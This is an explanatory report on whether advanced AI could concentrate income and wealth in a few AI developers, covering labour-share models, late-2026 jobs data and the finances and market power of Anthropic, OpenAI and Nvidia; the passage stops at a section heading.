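# Economic concentration when most people depend on a few AI firms for income support

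## What is the scenario, and what would have to be true for it to happen?

Some economists, technology executives and artificial intelligence (AI) risk researchers have considered a future in which a few companies and their owners receive most income and hold most wealth. Nearly everyone else has little or no paid work and lives on a regular payment that those companies finance. The companies are AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Chip makers and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are separate businesses, although Google belongs to both groups. No country is in this situation in late 2026. The scenario usually assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Some people fear that the payment would be small and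 that recipients would lose the means to make anyone keep paying.

A hypothetical couple in Ohio is raising two children some years after such a change. She was an accountant and he drove a delivery van, but machines now do both jobs for less than either of them could live on. She earns $2,000 a year minding neighbours' children, and their savings bring in another $1,000. Each adult also receives $13,500 a year, the sum that Sam Altman (2021), the head of OpenAI, projected for the early 2030s from a tax on companies and land. These payments make up $27,000 of the family's $30,000 income, and three or four AI developers fund them. If the payments stopped, the family would have $3,000 a year and no employer to turn to.

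### Some terms

Suppose a barber shop has $100 left after paying for shampoo and electricity. If $70 goes to the barbers and $30 to whoever owns the chairs and the premises, the labour share is 70% and the capital share is 30%. Economists split a country's income the same way, between pay for work and income for owners of assets. In rich countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

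Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. If a barber would stay open for $20 and gets $30 only because the town has no other barber, $10 of that is rent.

A flat transfer pays everyone the same amount regardless of income, so if a cleaner gets $1,000, a surgeon does too. Universal basic income (UBI) is a flat transfer paid in cash, regularly and without conditions. Transfer dependence is the share of a household's income that comes from the transfer, which is 90% for the couple in Ohio. The share can also be small. Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill whose first dividend would pay about $1,000 a person, according to an estimate in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026). A family of four with $80,000 in wages would get about 5% of its income from that dividend.

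### Four conditions

The scenario needs all of the following:

1. Most people's income from work disappears, or shrinks to a minor part of what they live on.
2. The gains from AI go to owners, and not to customers through lower prices.
3. Those owners are few, and their fortunes lie in AI developers.
4. Most other people live on a flat transfer that those firms finance.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold, and each failure gives a different world.

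As long as production needs people, extra machines tend to raise wages, because each machine is worth less without someone to use it. In Trammell's example, a third hammer adds little when the worker has two hands. Owners who accumulate capital therefore drive down their own returns, and he thinks this is why capital accumulation by the rich has not been self-reinforcing so far. If AI and robots could do everything a worker does, machines would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to capital would climb towards 100%. But if some important goods still needed human hands or human judgement, demand for that work would soar, and Trammell accepts that labour's share could even rise. AI developers might still be enormously rich, but the couple in Ohio would pay their bills out of wages and treat any transfer as a bonus.

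Owners can also fail to keep the gains. Trammell gives the example of a small group that owns every oasis in a desert. They live well while water is scarce. If they all dig new wells, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, so their combined income drops and everyone who drinks benefits. His example is about capital in general, but it also fits AI developers that sell near-identical models and undercut one another until little rent is left. If wages had vanished too, goods would be cheap, but a family without any income still could not buy them. AI developers would earn too little to fund income support, so someone else, perhaps landowners, would have to. More likely, owners and customers would share the gains. Altman's projection relied on falling prices to make $13,500 go further, so he assumed that customers would get part of the gains.

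The scenario is most specific about ownership, and one way it could fail is if shares were spread widely. People would then live on dividends as small investors and need no transfer. Ownership is far from that widespread now. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and 42% held no stocks as of 2022. Trammell also gives Gini coefficients for the United States, which run from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. They are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks.

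Wealth might also be concentrated among a few owners who hold it outside the AI developers. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners that include Amazon and Google, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and a developer that hands most of its revenue to its suppliers keeps little of the profit. Trammell predicts that wealth will eventually belong to whoever is richest when full automation arrives, saves the most and invests for the long run, but those people need not be the founders of AI companies.

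Finally, suppose that wages have disappeared, a few AI owners have the money, and there is no flat transfer. In the grim version, people without savings have nothing. In milder versions, the state provides housing and food directly, pays only the poor, or finances the transfer from another source. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country already supports large groups whose labour the market hardly values, above all the elderly. Large transfers to people who do not work are therefore familiar, but no country has had most of its working-age adults live on a payment financed by a few AI firms.

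The scenario requires all four conditions to hold, so a person can find each one plausible and still doubt that the scenario will happen. Someone who gave each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had come true, would give the scenario about a 6% chance. At 80% each, the chance would be about 41%. Nobody has measured these odds. Partial versions of the scenario would also matter, because a country where half the population had a transfer dependence of 60% would face many of the same problems.

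### Income, wealth and control

People often use "concentration" for three things that can change separately. Income is what someone receives in a year, wealth is the value of what they own, and control is the ability to decide what a company does or how an asset is used. Trammell notes that two private firms grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but that this contributes very little to income inequality because carrots generate so little of the country's income. A flat transfer can make incomes somewhat more equal while leaving the distribution of wealth and control unchanged.

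At Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, voting control is separate from ownership. Its seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times. A single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but carries no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders combined, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the arrangement to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and to the New York Times.

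The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, limits the founders' control because it elects and can remove a majority of the board. It too has no economic rights in the company. According to NDTV Profit, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who can.

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Divided equally among Americans, that income would come to about five dollars each. An NDTV Profit headline puts the net loss for the same half-year at $80.7 billion. The founders' fortunes therefore depend on what investors expect the company to earn later, and the profit that would have to support the couple in Ohio does not exist yet.

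This matters for any plan to give the public shares in AI companies. If the public held half of a company's value in shares with little or no voting power, it would collect half the dividends but might still lose every important decision.

### Three routes for the money

Money from an AI developer could reach a household in three ways, and the household's dependence on the firm would differ with each, even if the amount were the same.

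The government could tax AI developers and pay out the proceeds, as most UBI proposals assume. Recipients would then depend on their legislature, which they can help to vote out, and on its ability to collect the tax. AI firms would influence recipients indirectly, mainly by lobbying or threatening to invest abroad. Trammell expects the threat to invest abroad to grow. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all their new money in the other. The low-tax country would need around a decade to have twice as much capital as its rival at a 5% return, but only a year at a 100% return, which he thinks full automation might allow.

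The money can also reach people through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments. The developers hand over shares, and the fund pays citizens from the returns. OpenAI proposed such a fund in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI's version would start with donated shares, which industry sources put at between 1% and 5%, while Sanders's bill would make a 50% stake compulsory, according to Fortune (2026). Trammell and Ho stress that the fund keeps its claim on dividends wherever the company moves, and the payments don't depend on firms choosing to donate each year. But the couple's income now rises and falls with the firms' fortunes, unless the fund also holds other assets. If the shares go into people's own accounts instead, the scheme is universal basic capital, and each citizen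 directly collects the dividends and casts any votes the shares carry.

A company can also give money or shares directly to people. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that in October 2026 Elon Musk said he intended to give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX, his AI and space company. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund". TheBlaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the company as saying the fund could make "direct distributions to specific populations". If the company decides who gets such payments, they belong in this category rather than with public wealth funds, despite the fund's name. A family living on them would depend on the firm's profits and goodwill, with no vote over either. Both plans are far smaller than the scenario requires, and neither would replace a wage.

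### Who has described this future

Much of the public picture of this scenario comes from technology executives and investors. Altman wrote in 2021 that power would shift from labour to capital. The investor Vinod Khosla, who argues that AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030, told Fortune (2026) that the balance of income would shift dramatically. Musk has called for "universal high income" checks from the federal government, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged billionaires to back higher taxes on AI wealth before angrier people design them, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Altman, Musk and Amodei run AI developers and Khosla invests in technology, so all four have reasons to want investors to expect vast profits and voters to expect a share. Their forecasts are therefore weak evidence that wages will vanish.

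Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) built a model that links automation to the distribution of personal income and wealth, while most earlier work covered only wages. In *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, Kaushik Basu notes that the richest 0.001% of people already hold three times the wealth of the poorest half of humanity, and argues that ordinary people need a share of profits as well as an income floor.

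Writers on AI risk have also raised the question of power. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Trammell about runaway inequality and whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI. Others describe an "intelligence curse", by analogy with states that live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens.

Few of these people defend all four conditions. The executives mostly talk about lost wages and the payment, and Trammell's case concerns owners of capital in general. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), an economist's reply to Trammell and Patel, discusses two of their claims, which a reader can accept or reject separately. The first is that labour's share of income will go to zero. The second is that, if it does, a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Both the case for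 the tax and the rest of the scenario depend on the first claim.

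## Would most people lose their income from work?

Most people could lose their income from work if machines became good enough replacements for them. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages, a firm with an elasticity of 2 uses about 20% more machines per worker, so machines take up a larger share of its spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only about 5% more, and that share shrinks. The elasticity is high in a warehouse where robots can replace packers, and low at a taxi company, where each additional ordinary car needs another driver.

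### Why a smaller share can come with higher pay

The constant-elasticity production function puts this into numbers. In competitive markets it gives

capital share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r), with r = (s − 1)/s

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, s is the elasticity, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how heavily production relies on capital. Total output is the expression in brackets raised to the power 1/r.

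Take a = 0.4 and start with one worker and one machine. Output is 1 unit, of which the machine's owner gets 0.4 and the worker 0.6. Then machines become so cheap that the worker has 100 of them. If s is 2, r is one half, and the square root of 100 is 10. The capital share is therefore 4 divided by 4.6, or 87%. Output rises to 21.2 units, and the worker's remaining 13% comes to 2.76 units, 4.6 times the old wage. Other elasticities give very different results:

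| | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine, any elasticity | 1 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 100 machines, elasticity 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7% | 1.64 |
| 100 machines, elasticity 2 | 21.2 | 87% | 2.76 |
| 100 machines, perfect substitutes | 40.6 | 98.5% | 0.60 |

The worker whose share fell to 13% earns more than the one who kept 99%, so a falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling pay. But with an elasticity of 2, the worker falls behind the owner, whose income goes from two thirds of the worker's to almost seven times as much.

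In the bottom row, machines can do everything the worker does, and the wage stays at 0.60 while output rises fortyfold. Adding machines never lowers the wage in this formula. The wage falls only if machines take over tasks that previously required people.

### When pay itself would fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models that process. It splits work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. Machines can do every task that needs up to a certain amount of computing power, and that amount rises over time. Production needs all the tasks, so a shortage of any one holds back the rest. In the model, everyone who offers to work finds work, at a wage equal to what that work adds to output.

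Automation raises wages by relieving workers of some tasks and increasing output, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Suppose there are four machines for every worker and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. In Korinek and Suh's equations, the wage is then 1 when machines can do no tasks, about 2.6 when they can do 55% of them, and 1 again when they can do 80%. Output rises from 1 to 5 over the same range. At 80%, four machines cover four fifths of the tasks and one worker covers the last fifth, so the wage equals the return on a machine. In one of the paper's own examples, with ten machines per worker, the wage falls by about 85% once machines can do more than about 83% of tasks.

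Wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, because building more machines makes people scarce again and raises their wages. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year, so some human work always remains. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

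In the collapse, with the paper's parameter values, the wage ends about 64% below where it started and stays there while output grows by 18% a year. The simulations are not evidence of when AGI will arrive, because the 20-year and five-year dates are assumptions taken from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The hopeful version also depends on the assumptions. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and a tenth of income goes to its owners, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the shortage limits how many machines are worth building.

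Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, assuming that AI can do any job with enough computing power and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or food, and "supplementary" if it can, such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

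In both kinds of work, a worker's wage can't rise above the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If $15,000 of computing could do a year of the Ohio woman's accounting, no client would pay her more than $15,000 for it, however rich the country became. Her pay could stay the same for decades while the economy grew many times larger, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

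The result describes a distant limit. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21, which would equal the capacity of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and computing power has grown since, but it would have to grow enormously before it far exceeded the combined brainpower of humanity. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

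Restrepo is more optimistic than Korinek and Suh about wages. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers who moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way would make as much as they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to stay. Individual workers could still suffer large losses. If software breakthroughs set the pace of automation, Restrepo expects pay to fall suddenly for people when a machine learns to do their last remaining task, and expects large temporary premiums for those whose tasks machines cannot do yet.

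The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo starts from an economy in which people work without any computing power, and in the four-machine example above, full automation also returns the wage to what a worker earned without machines. But real workers already depend on equipment. A delivery driver in the AI-free zone would need a van, fuel and a depot, and would have to outbid AI firms for the energy and land. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails when other inputs are scarce. He replies that AI would help expand their supply, and that the total of wages and returns on land and similar resources would still rise. Families that rent their homes would gain little if that increase went to landowners.

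### Reasons to expect less

Everything so far assumes that AI will eventually replace people across the whole economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that the outcome depends on this assumption. If AI remains a tool that is useless without someone to direct it, it becomes very cheap, its share of income shrinks towards zero, and people keep a stable share. If it can do all essential work alone, income flows to the owners of computers and robots. Between these two cases, a shortage of robots could protect manual workers for a while, since manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. The Ohio accountant would then lose her salary some years before her husband lost his.

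The economist Daron Acemoglu is prominent among those who expect AI's economic effects to be small. Growiec and colleagues cite his work when they concede that AI's impact has been disappointing so far, outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They expect the effects to arrive late because adoption is slow and firms need time to reorganise. Modest effects from today's AI count against the prediction that wages will vanish within a few years, but they would not refute an economic model in which machines can do everything, because that model concerns a different technology.

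Some work might also stay human because buyers want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference is that strong. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, never tired and was always available, and whether anyone would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch".

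His reply is convincing where people are paying for a result, such as a healthy child. It is less convincing where the person doing the work is part of what they are buying, because no amount of computing can make a machine human. People still watch humans play chess, for example, even though chess programs have been better than every human player for many years.

It is harder to say how much of this work there would be and who would get it. If people spent 30% of their income on services that only humans could provide, and nearly all of that went to the workers, labour's share of income would stay near 30%. But a few star performers might collect most of it. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group earns rising wages while automation devalues the labour of the majority.

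Jobs could also survive if, as Fortune summarises Restrepo's view, most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing. Computing power might go to fusion energy or asteroid defence and leave restaurants much as they are. A waiter would keep his job and perhaps his present wage, but his pay could not keep up with the economy. If transfers did keep up, his wage would eventually become a minor part of his income, even if it never fell.

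### What the labour figures show in late 2026

Labour's share of income in the United States is drifting downwards, but the data do not show a mass loss of income from work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share at 53.0% of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share was 1.6% (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). At that pace it would take about 43 years to halve. On a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

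Hourly compensation, meanwhile, rose by 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Workers were getting a smaller share of a growing total, as in the production-function example with an elasticity of 2, though on a tiny scale. We can't tell from either share figure how much of the decline comes from AI.

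Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, uses US figures on AI adoption, pay and share ownership to assess whether more automation would raise or lower what households can consume, and finds that the US is near the boundary between those outcomes. This result is rough because Bayraktar chose several of the model's key parameters to illustrate scenarios rather than estimating them.

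The job numbers are mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Unemployment can fall even when employers cut jobs because fewer people are looking for work. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) attributes this to retirements and President Trump's immigration crackdown, and reports that some economists think unemployment may now hold steady with almost no new jobs each month. For now, AI is also creating work, as the boom in data centres has helped factories and building firms start hiring again.

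Low unemployment is only partly reassuring, because people with bills to pay may accept work at almost any wage. If AI were destroying labour income, the effect might appear first in wages or in who gets hired.

The best-known evidence about hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares how their employment changed from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* concludes that there is no sign of widespread job displacement.

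Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they laid more off, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than help with them.

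Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger at ADP's clients than in national surveys. The Harvard economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work is the cause. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, which weakens his explanation but does not explain why the decline began before ChatGPT. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

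AI probably explains part of the gap, because the declines closely track the kind of AI use, but nobody has established how much. Even if AI explained the whole gap, the lost pay would be a small part of the national total, because workers in their early twenties are few and earn less than average. The loss would become much larger if it persisted into their thirties and forties, but so far experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

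## Would the profits go to a few AI developers?

If machines took over most work, the owners of capital would receive most of the country's income. Those owners might be the shareholders of AI developers. But developers buy computing power from other firms, which buy chips, electricity and land, and any of these suppliers might be better able than the developers to charge high prices.

### One dollar through the chain

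Suppose a hardware shop pays $1 for bookkeeping software. The software company pays an AI developer 50 cents to use a model. The developer rents computers from a cloud provider, and the cloud provider pays for chips, power and land.

Company accounts suggest how those 50 cents might be divided. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and took in $17.0 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). At that ratio, the developer would spend 29 of its 50 cents on computing. If the cloud provider spends 60% of that on Nvidia chips, Nvidia receives about 17 cents. Nvidia's net profit was 56% of its revenue in its latest quarter, so about 10 cents of the shop's dollar would become Nvidia's profit. A developer with Anthropic's results would lose nearly 2 cents. The 50 cents and the 60% are made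 up, and Anthropic also uses chips that Google and Amazon design, so the real division could be quite different.

Each firm's share of the profits depends on how easily its customers could replace it. The bookkeeping company can earn a good margin if it holds years of the shop's records and moving them would be a nuisance. If not, the developer can sell its own bookkeeping product directly to the shop. Anthropic already sells applications as well as access to its models. Among customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, the share using both rose from around 30% in late 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

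Cloud providers can charge more when computers are scarce. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter and told investors that short-notice computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This premium will disappear if cloud firms build capacity faster than demand grows.

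Nvidia has the strongest position now. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so products it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. But Nvidia depends on suppliers. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the latest increase was mainly for memory chips. If memory makers can raise their prices, some of Nvidia's margin will go to them.

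Electricity and land could matter more in the long run. A developer can copy a model in minutes, but land beside a large power station is scarce, so its owner can charge a premium until someone builds another power station or finds a way to use less electricity. Lenders and investors also want a return at every step, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats capital as a layer of the industry alongside hardware, infrastructure and models.

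The number of firms at each step of the AI supply chain is a poor measure of market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in that chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers. Three cloud providers might compete hard, while the only maker of an obscure component could charge almost anything.

### The accounts in late 2026

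The figures below are for each company's latest quarter. Nvidia's ended about four weeks after the others.

| | Revenue | Profit or loss | Commitments or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | $895 billion, nearly all for computing |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion | $750 billion to $856 billion for computing |
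| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | $390 billion to its own suppliers |

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable of the developers' because it had to publish them to sell shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October and added unaudited third-quarter results on 2 November. The operating loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's adjusted profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

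Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter and about $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Most of this was an accounting charge. The company had raised money with notes that convert into shares, and the shares it owed rose in value as the company did. Very little cash left the company, which still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

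OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations. The Information reported that it lost $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter (cited in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount*, 2026). The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion (cited in Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

Reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss differ even more. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives $21 billion, while Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gives about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents. Spending of $34 billion less revenue of $13 billion leaves a loss of $21 billion, so the larger figure presumably includes charges other than operating costs.

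NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion in revenue from data centres. Its profit in one quarter was almost four times Anthropic's revenue. The AI boom was therefore already producing very large profits in late 2026, but not for the two best-known independent developers.

### Why a few developers might pull ahead

The present losses could be the cost of winning a market that later supports only one or two firms. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving another customer is cheap. Suppose training costs $10 billion and each customer then needs $20 of computing a year. A single firm with 100 million customers would cover its costs in the first year by charging each $120. If four firms split those customers equally and each trained its own model, each would have to charge $420. A firm with a larger share could undercut the others and still make money.

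In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued from this cost structure that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models. They also worried that a company with the best model could extend its monopoly into the businesses that depend on it, as the developer in the bookkeeping example might. In 2025, they described competition among the leading developers as fierce but still thought that economies of scale could tip the market towards a few of them.

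Access to computing also favours firms that are already large. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, so a newcomer with an equally good model would still have to find the machines to run it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and few newcomers could raise that much. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which supply its computing, were among the companies in line to buy $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the stock-market listing, according to WGCU. These suppliers have reasons to help Anthropic, because they profit when it buys their computing and would profit again if its shares rose.

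AI that speeds up its owner's research could widen a small lead. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and AI then doubles the speed of research at both. The follower might still match each new model three months later, but the gap would then equal six months of progress at the old pace, so customers would notice a bigger difference between the two products. The three-month lead would grow if only the leader had this AI, and would shrink if rivals could copy the leader's methods.

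There are early signs of such a speed-up. By Anthropic's own count, its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Rijo reports that Anthropic also told investors it might "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. That warning implies that Anthropic expects rivals to try the same. But having AI write most of the code does not necessarily make research several times faster, since researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them.

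Customers may find it hard to switch developers. A company that has built its accounts department around one developer's model would have to test a replacement, rewrite software and retrain staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before (a net revenue retention of about 900%). That is strong evidence of demand but weak evidence of lock-in, because customers who are free to leave also spend more when they like the product.

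Business spending has shifted quickly between the two leading developers. OpenAI's share of business spending on the two rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal analysis. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many developers' models through one connection. OpenRouter's users probably switch more readily than a bank would, but the figures show that some customers will leave within weeks for a better model.

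Anthropic's largest customers could also bargain. Five of them supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and most customers pay by usage. Anthropic warned investors that some large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

### Why their profits might not last

A developer's best model soon faces cheaper rivals. Price cuts that came with new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine jobs such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other models in its range, according to PYMNTS.

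Developers can respond by releasing better models, which customers will pay more for. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Protecting profit margins this way is expensive because each model has only a short time to earn back its training cost.

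Open-weight models shorten that time. Their developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so any firm with suitable computers can run it and sell access. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were a few months behind the best closed ones. After those few months, the price of a given ability should fall towards the cost of the computing needed to run it. Hindustan Times reports that, on the day of the listing, some investors doubted whether Anthropic could withstand cheaper open-source rivals.

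This is especially important if mass job loss occurs. Once a model can do all of the Ohio accountant's work, her former clients have little reason to pay extra for a more capable one. An open-weight model that reached the same standard six months later would be good enough. The best model might still command a high price in drug research or weapons design, where being slightly better than a competitor is worth a great deal. But a developer would find it hard to keep capturing the wages that people once earned in ordinary jobs.

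Open-weight competition might weaken, however. A company that gives its model away needs another source of income, such as advertising or cloud services, to pay for training. As training costs rise, fewer companies may be willing to publish their best models. A government might also ban the release of models that it considers dangerous. So although open-weight models lag by only a few months in 2026, they may lag by more after AGI.

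Long-term commitments could also send the money to suppliers. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, about $447.5 billion falls due before December 2030, according to The Tribune. That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic's revenue could easily pass $100 billion if it kept growing at close to its recent pace. If growth stopped, suppliers would still expect payment, because most of the large cloud contracts can't be cancelled. These include about $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to thezvi, and $121.3 billion with Google, according to Rijo.

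OpenAI has less room for error. In February it told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing, and in a July presentation it raised this to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The Wall Street Journal more recently put the figure at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to $105 billion that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook.

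These commitments also help keep competitors out. A developer that reserves computing capacity years ahead pays less for it than a firm buying at short notice, and leaves less for everyone else. The contracts could protect Anthropic in a boom, but they could also bankrupt it in a slump.

### Where the money goes if developers compete

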